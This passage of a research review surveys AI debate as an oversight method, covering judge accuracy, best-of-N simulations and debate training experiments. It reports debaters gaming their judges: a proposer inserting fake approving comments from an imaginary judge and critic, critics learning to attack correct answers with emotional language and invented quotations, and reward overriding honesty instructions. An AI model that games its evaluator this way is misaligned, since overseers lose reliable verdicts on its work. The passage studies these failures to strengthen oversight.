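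Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, the critic explained that a program accepted totals too small for any tree of the required kind. The judge tried a three-node tree that neither debater had tested, confirmed the error and rejected the program. In the other, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

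This evidence is limited because the two pairings that failed the second condition also failed the first, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters on its own. No person verified the reviewer's labels either. In the follow-up, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably mostly rubber-stamping. It can't have copied the critic every time, because its recall would then have been zero when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may also be because the questions critics get wrong are harder.

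The critics in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, because they could agree with the proposer and both could win. A commenter on the follow-up objected that the setup was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. The results therefore show how much a weak judge gains from a stronger model's sincere second opinion, but not what happens if the critic is trying to deceive the judge.

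### An audit before using debate on a new task

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate had little to no benefit over a lone judge in detecting deliberate sabotage in AI safety research. A team can look for early signs of such a failure by testing the two conditions on a small sample. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on problems with known answers and using debate only where the critic has an advantage.

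In a hypothetical example, a team has 200 solutions to a new kind of problem and knows that 120 are right and 80 are wrong. For each solution, the team records the judge's verdict after seeing only the solution, the critic's verdict, and the judge's verdict after reading the critique.

| Verdicts | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
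| Judge alone | 102 | 18 | 48 | 32 | 67% | 0.62 |
| Critic | 110 | 10 | 24 | 56 | 83% | 0.82 |
| Judge after the critique | 112 | 8 | 22 | 58 | 85% | 0.84 |

The critic is clearly better than the judge alone, so the first condition holds. The apparent success in the last row doesn't show that the judge is checking the critic, because a judge that simply copied the critic would have reached 83%. To test this, the team has to separate the judge's verdicts by whether the critic was right.

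| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic right (166 cases) | 156 | 10 |
| Critic wrong (34 cases) | 14 | 20 |

The judge corrected the critic 14 times and wrongly overruled it 10 times, a net gain of only four correct verdicts. If the critic is trustworthy, the team could save money by using its verdicts directly. But debate is meant for models that nobody can yet trust, so the lower row, where the critic was wrong, matters most. This judge accepted 20 of the 34 mistaken critiques, even though none was meant to deceive it.

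The lower row also has the fewest cases. With 14 successes out of 34, the judge's true rate of catching a wrong critique could be anywhere from about 26% to 58%. A better critic would make fewer mistakes, leaving even fewer cases to measure. The team could get more by planting false critiques written by a model instructed to be as convincing as possible. If the judge missed most of those, a good score in the first table would be little reason to trust it.

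The audit requires known answers, so it can cover only the easier or older problems in a field. Its results also apply only to the version of the critic that was tested, so a team that trains the critic on the judge's verdicts would have to repeat the audit during training.

### Letting the debaters agree

If weak judges struggle to choose between two arguments, the debaters can try to settle the matter themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this idea, which comes from human mediation. Two models answer the same question. If they disagree, each looks for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, a model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The process stops when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

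The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently, with one of them correct. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

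The cooperative method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, models and judges. Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. On average, always trusting the generally stronger model would have done slightly better than either method, but this requires knowing which model is stronger. Results also differed widely between pairs of models. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, cooperation reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for the stronger model alone. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone.

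The judge had almost no effect on these results. The two models agreed on about 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models persuaded each other of the correct answer. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap, the judge accepted it.

The paper assumes that both models are honest and says that a dishonest one would threaten both debate and the cooperative method. The cooperative method seems more exposed, because a dishonest model only has to hold firm until the other gives in. GPT-4o and Kimi K2 gave up right answers even when their partners were not trying to deceive them. The paper's figures on how often each model changed its answer imply that GPT-4o gave up a right answer about 86% of the time when its partner disagreed, and a wrong answer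 about equally often. Kimi K2 was steadier, but still gave up a right answer 27% of the time.

In a debate, the honest side isn't allowed to concede, so the judge learns that someone disputes the false answer. A judge that does no better than chance gains little from knowing this, but a stronger judge might gain more. In the same paper, the cooperative method was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judges but about 3 points behind with stronger ones. Debaters who share a goal might also tell consistent lies, which is the concern that led Irving and colleagues to make the debaters opponents.

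To test this directly, researchers could assign one of the two models the wrong answer, instruct it to persuade its partner, and compare the judge's accuracy under both protocols. Until someone runs this test, the cooperative method is best suited to models whose honesty is not in doubt.

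## Simulating stronger debaters before any training

Most of the AI debaters in these experiments argued as a prompt told them to. Training also reinforces whatever wins debates. If a prompted debater wins one debate in a thousand by exploiting a weakness in the judge, training rewards that win like any other and makes the trick more common. A protocol can therefore work well with prompted debaters but fail once they have learned what persuades the judge.

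Best-of-N sampling imitates some of this pressure without training the model. The model writes N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so a larger N means a more thorough search. Khan and colleagues used it to make their debaters more persuasive.

### What selection has in common with training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. A large reward model played the part of the human raters, so its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the team then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The score under optimization kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the true score followed the curve

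*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 for N = 10 and about 10 for N = 60,000, the largest N they tried.

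Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-N did for the same gain, so the two methods look different when plotted against divergence. They look much more alike when the true score is plotted against the score being optimized, which is the main reason to treat best-of-N as a stand-in for training. The match is imperfect, because reinforcement learning reached a higher true score before that score declined. These experiments also didn't include an opponent.

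The amount of optimization a learned judge can withstand depends on how many human judgments it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence. Doubling the useful *K* therefore requires squaring *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. This is discouraging for the 2018 plan to train a model on a sample of human verdicts, because collecting more verdicts adds little room for optimization.

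### Selecting for both sides

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied best-of-N to both debaters in 2026. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The proposer writes N solutions, and the critic writes M critiques of each. A weaker model judges every pair, and its score is the probability it gives to the solution being correct.
2. For each solution, the critic gets the best of *m* critiques, meaning the one with the lowest score. This gives the solution an expected score.
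3. The proposer gets the best of *n* solutions, ranked by those expected scores.
4. The experimenters calculate how likely the selected solution is to be correct.

Nobody has to draw new samples for each *n*. If a solution has rank *r* in a pool of N, with N the highest score, best-of-*n* picks it with probability

(*r*/N)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/N)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws ranks higher, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the critic's choice.

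Suppose a programming problem has three solutions with two critiques each, and only solution A is correct. Solution B looks more polished than A but fails on an unusual input, which its second critique points out.

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Expected score, *m* = 1 | Expected score, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
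| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Without a critic, the judge ranks B first and A second. A proposer that picks at random chooses the correct answer, A, a third of the time. With best-of-4 it picks A with probability (2/3)⁴ − (1/3)⁴, or 18.5%, and with best-of-10 only 1.7%, so the proposer is right less often the more it optimizes for the judge's approval. With a critic, the judge ranks A first, and the proposer picks it 80.2% of the time with best-of-4 and 98.3% with best-of-10.

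The critic reverses the choice even at *m* = 1, when it uses its two critiques equally often. Choosing critiques more carefully lowers B's score further, but A is already ahead. The more careful choice would change the ranking if critique 2 lowered B's score only to 0.45. B would then stay ahead of A at *m* = 1, with 0.625 against 0.60, but fall behind at *m* = 2, with about 0.54 against 0.575.

### What the simulation found

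Arcadia Alignment ran the method on 28 questions from three sets: competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and theorems to prove in Lean (miniF2F). In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters and a smaller Qwen model judged. The team chose questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, so that there would be both right and wrong solutions. They sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That takes about 52,500 calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500 for the debaters and $3 for the judge. Almost all the calls are rebuttals, and adding another turn would multiply the number again.

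When the proposer optimized against the judge alone, its accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems it hacked the judge, winning more often while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, where the proposer won less often but its accuracy rose.

A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it convinced the judge more often but lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer extra thinking time helped more than debate on these proofs, but less on the other two sets. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy without one.

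Optimizing the critic made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy. This held for several debaters and judges, and for a second set of 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. But the method could easily miss a small effect. As *m* grows, the result depends on fewer critiques and becomes noisier. On the programming problems, the 95% intervals were too wide to tell whether an apparent small gain was real. The questions may also have been too easy, since in some settings an ordinary critic already left little room for improvement.

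A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post offers another explanation, that much of the critic's value may come from having the judge score a solution several times, and less from having an opponent that argues to win. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the strongest critique added very little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. In the three-solution example, too, averaging over both critiques is enough to put A first.

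Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, typically where they could just manage to find a counterexample. One problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it was given. In a weak critique, the critic tried a star with two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps and found that the formula gave the same answer. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same star and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell from 0.59 to zero.

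The true average is 5, made up of one step to the first end, one back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The formula was wrong, but both critiques contained miscalculations, and the stronger one won with an error that happened to favour the critic. The prompt forbade critics to concede, so they also attacked correct solutions. A judge that doesn't notice such errors could therefore reject a correct solution because of one.

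### How far this predicts training

Arcadia Alignment considers success in the simulation necessary but not sufficient for success in training. However, success in the simulation may not be necessary, because reinforcement learning reached a higher true score than best-of-N in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Best-of-N differs from training most clearly in that it picks among answers the model already gives, one question at a time. Training can build up behaviour that the original model almost never shows, and it favours tricks that work on many questions, such as a phrase that makes the judge trust any solution. The simulation can't find a trick that doesn't appear in any of its 50 samples. Best-of-10 also applies only mild pressure, although it raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and produced judge hacking on some tasks. Arcadia Alignment therefore puts more trust in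 whether accuracy rises or falls as the win rate increases than in the level of accuracy reached.

The players were also simpler than they would be in training. The judge had to answer with a single word because the method needs finely graded scores, but letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. The debaters had no private scratchpad, so a critic would often announce a flaw, work through it in front of the judge, find that it was not a flaw and move on to the next. By the time it found a real one, the judge had reason to doubt it. The team did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

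Training is partly random, so no test of the starting model can fully predict its outcome. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks under 33 training recipes. A model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when detectable cheating would begin, because the timing also depended on the recipe and on chance. For example, cheating began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. The paper's simulator predicts a range of starting times for a given recipe, and changes to training based on its predictions delayed the onset by 96.6%. These runs did not involve debate, but they suggest that a team should simulate the training recipe as well as the protocol.

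### Revealing parts of a picture

In debates about images, researchers can go beyond sampling and compute nearly perfect play, because there are few possible moves and the judge is a small program. In the 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise handwritten digits from randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. The debaters needed no training, because a search program tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

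Debate with six pixels reached 88.9% accuracy when the liar had to commit to one false digit. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with that commitment and to 59.7% without it. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. This rule kept an honest debater from ruling out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

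Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so their result doesn't show that the opponent was useful. A single adviser who chose the pixels might have done as well.

A 2026 repetition of the experiment added that comparison. The judge saw four of a picture's 36 cells. In consultancy, Alice named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In debate, Bob chose two of the four and tried to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's answer. The researchers used digits, clothing and photographs, each in an original version and a "whitened" version with the simplest statistical differences between the classes removed.

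They also varied how hard the players optimized by using *quantilizers*, which rank their options and pick at random from the top *k*. With *k* = 1, a quantilizer always takes the best option. With the largest *k*, it chooses cells at random, but Alice still names the answer with the highest expected score, so she is averaging the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The table shows how often the answer was right with a fixed judge.

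| Pictures | Judge with one random set | Average over all sets | Consultancy, full optimization | Debate, full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

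As optimization increased, consultancy lost between 3 and 23 points, while debate stayed fairly flat. A consultant who can search every set of cells will find the rare ones that fool the judge. If only one set in a thousand fools the judge, the consultant still has about 59 to choose from, even though those sets hardly affect an average. In debate, Alice controls only half of the cells, so she can't steer the judge to one of those sets.

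But averaging achieves nearly the same thing without an opponent. Even at its best level of optimization, debate beat the average by less than one point on four of the six sets of pictures, and by at most 2.9 points on any set. A classifier that sees the whole picture did much better than both, and was right 97% of the time on whitened clothing. Debate seems to have worked here mainly by limiting how far Alice could exploit the judge, and it did little to help the judge learn more from the evidence.

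The researchers then trained the judges on the evidence that each protocol produced. Irving and colleagues had avoided this because training the judge requires the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without. The newer argument for training is that the theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, and a judge with correctable blind spots can make debate look good for reasons outside the theory. A trained judge is therefore better for testing why debate works, although a fixed judge is closer to how developers would use it.

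Debate's advantage disappeared with trained judges that could see Alice's answer. On digits, consultancy was right 94.4% of the time and the best form of debate 94.1%. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Debates with four alternating turns did worse than debates with two, and the researchers could not explain why. The judges had learned to accept Alice's answer most of the time while penalising lies they could detect, which kept her mostly honest even without Bob.

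One version of the rules also let both debaters name the same answer before revealing anything. When they did, their payoffs were zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative cells. Judges who could not see the answers scored about 58%, no better than when the cells were chosen at random. Letting Bob name his answer only after all the cells are visible avoids this, because Alice still has to reveal evidence that supports her answer.

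The averaging baseline is unusually strong for pictures because a few random cells usually point towards the right answer, whereas random lines from a book would rarely settle a question about its plot. The players also exchanged no arguments, so the judge could not use their reasoning. The researchers expect arguments to help debate more on tasks where the judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to work out what follows from it. Before testing such a task, they recommend checking that a lone consultant does better by lying, since otherwise an opponent has nothing to correct.

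## Training debaters and checking whether they learn to fool the judge

Simulations can't show what a model would learn over a long training run, so researchers also have to train debaters. They do this on questions with known answers. In the debate experiments, they keep those answers out of the rewards and use them only to check what the debaters are learning.

### What to track during a run

The most important measurement is the proposer's accuracy, the share of its opening answers that are right, because developers want to deploy those answers. Researchers also track the proposer's reward and how well the judge's verdicts match the truth.

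Suppose a share *p* of the solutions are right, and the judge approves a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward is then

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

As long as the judge favours right solutions (*a* > *b*), a fall in accuracy (*p*) lowers the reward unless *a* or *b* rises. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, the proposer has therefore become better at winning approval but worse at the task, which is a sign of judge hacking.

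To measure the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 training experiment. Let *TP* be the number of right solutions the judge approves, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it approves and *FN* the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, whichever debater causes it. This hypothetical example shows why, using 100 solutions from each stage of training.

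| Stage of training | Right solutions | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 60 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Later, if the proposer fools the judge | 62 | 61 | 33 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Later, if the critic fools the judge | 74 | 15 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Later, if neither does | 75 | 66 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

When the critic fools the judge, the proposer's reward collapses even though its accuracy has risen. Someone who tracked only the reward would think the proposer was getting worse, and accuracy alone would not reveal a problem. The MCC shows that the judge's verdicts have lost most of their value.

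### Training with assigned sides

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and they argued for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge could not see. The researchers fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, partly because the original model sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

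Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge they had trained against. Swapping the judge is an easy check for hacking that doesn't require known answers, but it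 would miss weaknesses that both judges share.

Because the researchers assigned the sides, this experiment can't show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

### A critic that learned to attack right answers

A 2026 experiment with open models let the proposer choose its answer. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic replied. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another whose rewards came directly from the true answers.

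The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate scored between the run without a critic and the run with true answers. When Qwen itself was the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because it could already identify correct solutions almost perfectly.

After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the weak judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to open by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend was slower and less extreme with the stronger judge.

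The researchers blame the rules for this. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no reason to admit that a solution is right. It also speaks last, so nobody can answer its final statement. The researchers suggest, but had not yet tried, penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

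The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its right answers. This is possible because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the hypothetical table, right solutions have a 20% chance of approval against the critic that fools the judge, and wrong ones have a 4% chance. Right solutions still score higher on average, so training favours them. If the judge rejected everything, all the attempts would score the same and the proposer would learn nothing.

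This is early evidence, because the published curves come from a single random seed, the researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic, and they did not test a critic that stays fixed. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so other teams could afford to repeat it.

### Debate against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fixed as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

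The same model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution, and it learned from both roles. Each could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. In the baseline, Alice faced the judge without Bob. Another run rewarded her for matching the true answers, as an approximate upper limit.

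When trained without Bob, Alice learned to write fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained these when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has finished letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The correct answer is 704. The secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive before, between or after the other remaining letters are typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible selection of remaining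 letters gives 704. Alice assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, so she counted only one order for each selection and answered 128. Her solution included an imaginary Bob who found the logic sound and an imaginary judge who found it easy to follow, and the real judge approved it.

With a real Bob, Alice stopped showing these behaviours late in training, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline, and peak accuracy was higher.

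| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the share of the performance gap that debate recovered:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

The intervals are compatible with a figure anywhere from about 17% to 79%, and they are too narrow because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The upper limit also comes from a single run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate.

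Accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, while baseline accuracy fell as training continued. This is the more useful result because a developer working on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable.

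### What the critic learned

Some of Bob's critiques were what the designers of debate had hoped for. In one problem about the minimum of an expression, Alice based her answer on a value that an equation could not produce. Bob explained in under 100 words that the equation would then have one real root instead of the three it needed, and the judge ruled against Alice.

But Bob also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. His prompt told him to confirm right solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end, the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. He rarely conceded, and he argued just as he did in a run whose prompt told him to attack. When allowed 150 words, he turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up.

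Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players, because Bob dominated the preliminary runs that had no word limit. Word limits worked here, but they also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error that takes more than 150 words to describe. A developer who relies on them protects the judge by making the critic less useful, and this loss is likely to grow as the problems get harder.

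The researchers also tried to reduce hacking without using a critic. They had the judge choose between two solutions, but Alice hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

In preliminary tests, debates against a critic that did not learn went no better than training without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. In Arcadia Alignment's simulations, however, an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimized one. This may be because a long training run optimizes Alice enough to find a fixed critic's blind spots, while choosing the best of ten solutions does not.

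To find out what was limiting Bob's progress, the team froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge may be too noisy to learn from, or it may change its verdict too rarely. This fits the view of Elasky and colleagues that a knowledgeable critic is not enough, because the judge must also make good use of the critique.

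Another test suggests that judge hacking spreads easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Alice's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics she learned from true answers. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a few exploitable questions in the training data could teach a habit that affects all the others.

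### A weaker judge and debaters told to mislead

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts got worse fastest when Alice had no opponent. They held up better when she faced Bob, and better still when she could reply to him. Accuracy was also lowest without an opponent and highest when Alice could reply. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

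The debaters' conduct was less encouraging. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Her opening solutions still improved, and those are the only part the developer would keep. But this judge was assessing mathematics, so it could check the debaters' claims against the calculation. It would have less to check them against on a question of taste or policy.

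In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she complied, though she sometimes mentioned the instruction in her solution. Her accuracy started far lower than usual, but with training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her accuracy rose to about its normal peak both with and without Bob. Debate again did better than the baseline at keeping the judge's verdicts accurate.

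With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to aim for the wrong verdict. Alice's accuracy still roughly matched that of ordinary debate, but Bob kept inventing errors and convincing the judge they were real.

The result shows that the reward can overcome a bad instruction, but this is a fairly mild test. From the start, Alice lost reward whenever she obeyed the prompt and the judge noticed, so training pushed her to stop. A model that already had a hidden aim could answer correctly throughout training and still keep that aim. Kenton and colleagues leave such learned misbehaviour to future work.

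### Why the two experiments differ

| | Experiment with Qwen debaters | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average of eight votes |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per turn (over 500 words) | 50–150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, except in runs with a rebuttal |
| Problems | Mostly within the debaters' ability from the start | Harder, with more room to improve |
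| Proposer's accuracy | Above the run without a critic when the judge was weak | Higher peak than without a critic, and no later decline |
| Judge's verdicts | Much worse in the longer debate with the weak judge | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

In both experiments, debate with a weaker judge produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, and a critic that could write enough learned to get the judge to reject correct answers. The results differ on whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable.

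The limit on the critic's output is a more likely cause of this, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked the judge in preliminary runs without that limit. Speaking last can't explain it, because Bob also spoke last in their main runs.

The judge's strength probably matters as well. Both teams tried a stronger and a weaker judge, and in both cases the critic fooled the weaker one more easily.

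Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the difficulty of the problems matters. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they think this is why the other team restricted how long it could reason. Easy problems also change what a critic can learn. If nine solutions in ten are right, a critic has a real error to point out in only one debate in ten and can win the rest only by misleading the judge. When a quarter or more of the solutions are wrong, looking for real errors is more rewarding.

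The two teams also used different models and training methods, so these explanations remain guesses. Retraining the Qwen debaters with a limit of 100 words per critique and no other changes would show how much of the difference is due to the limit.

### A first attempt with provers and estimators

The protocols in these experiments are simple and have no proof that honesty wins under them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train debaters for the prover-estimator protocol, which does have one. The prover broke a claim about a story into sub-claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. At the end, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human and checked the last claim several times, and the majority decided.

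The main debaters were two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one as the prover and one as the estimator. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, because in the theory the estimator should adapt to a prover who changes slowly. The estimator learned directly from the checkers' labels, while the prover was rewarded for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching the right answer.

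Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters looked similar. Guan and Hou compare what the theory assumes with what they observed.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its errors varied widely and did not steadily shrink |
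| Breakdowns into sub-claims are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| Each player adapts well to the other | The prover hardly changed from the starting model |
| The final checks are reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

These problems reinforced each other. When the sub-claims made little sense, the checkers' labels became unreliable, the estimator learned from bad labels, and the prover's reward barely reflected how good its argument was.

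Guan and Hou's experiment is too small to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. With at most 100 iterations, the prover in the main run received about 20 updates, and a penalty discouraged it from moving away from the starting model. It changed too little to show where longer training would lead. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. But the experiment does show that a prover has to be able to break a claim into sensible parts before it can learn anything from the game, and very small models can't do this. Guan and Hou sensibly recommend checking the reliability of the labels and training the estimator separately before the game begins.

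### An equilibrium that training may not reach

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. Training should end up at an equilibrium, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will, and doesn't cover how Alice answers if it doesn't.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how hard it is to reach an equilibrium in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They use the idea of *regret*, the extra reward a player could have earned by playing the same move in every round, if it had chosen the best such move in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The difficulty is the number of possible moves, *N*. If a reply is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters), *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for any algorithm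 to try.

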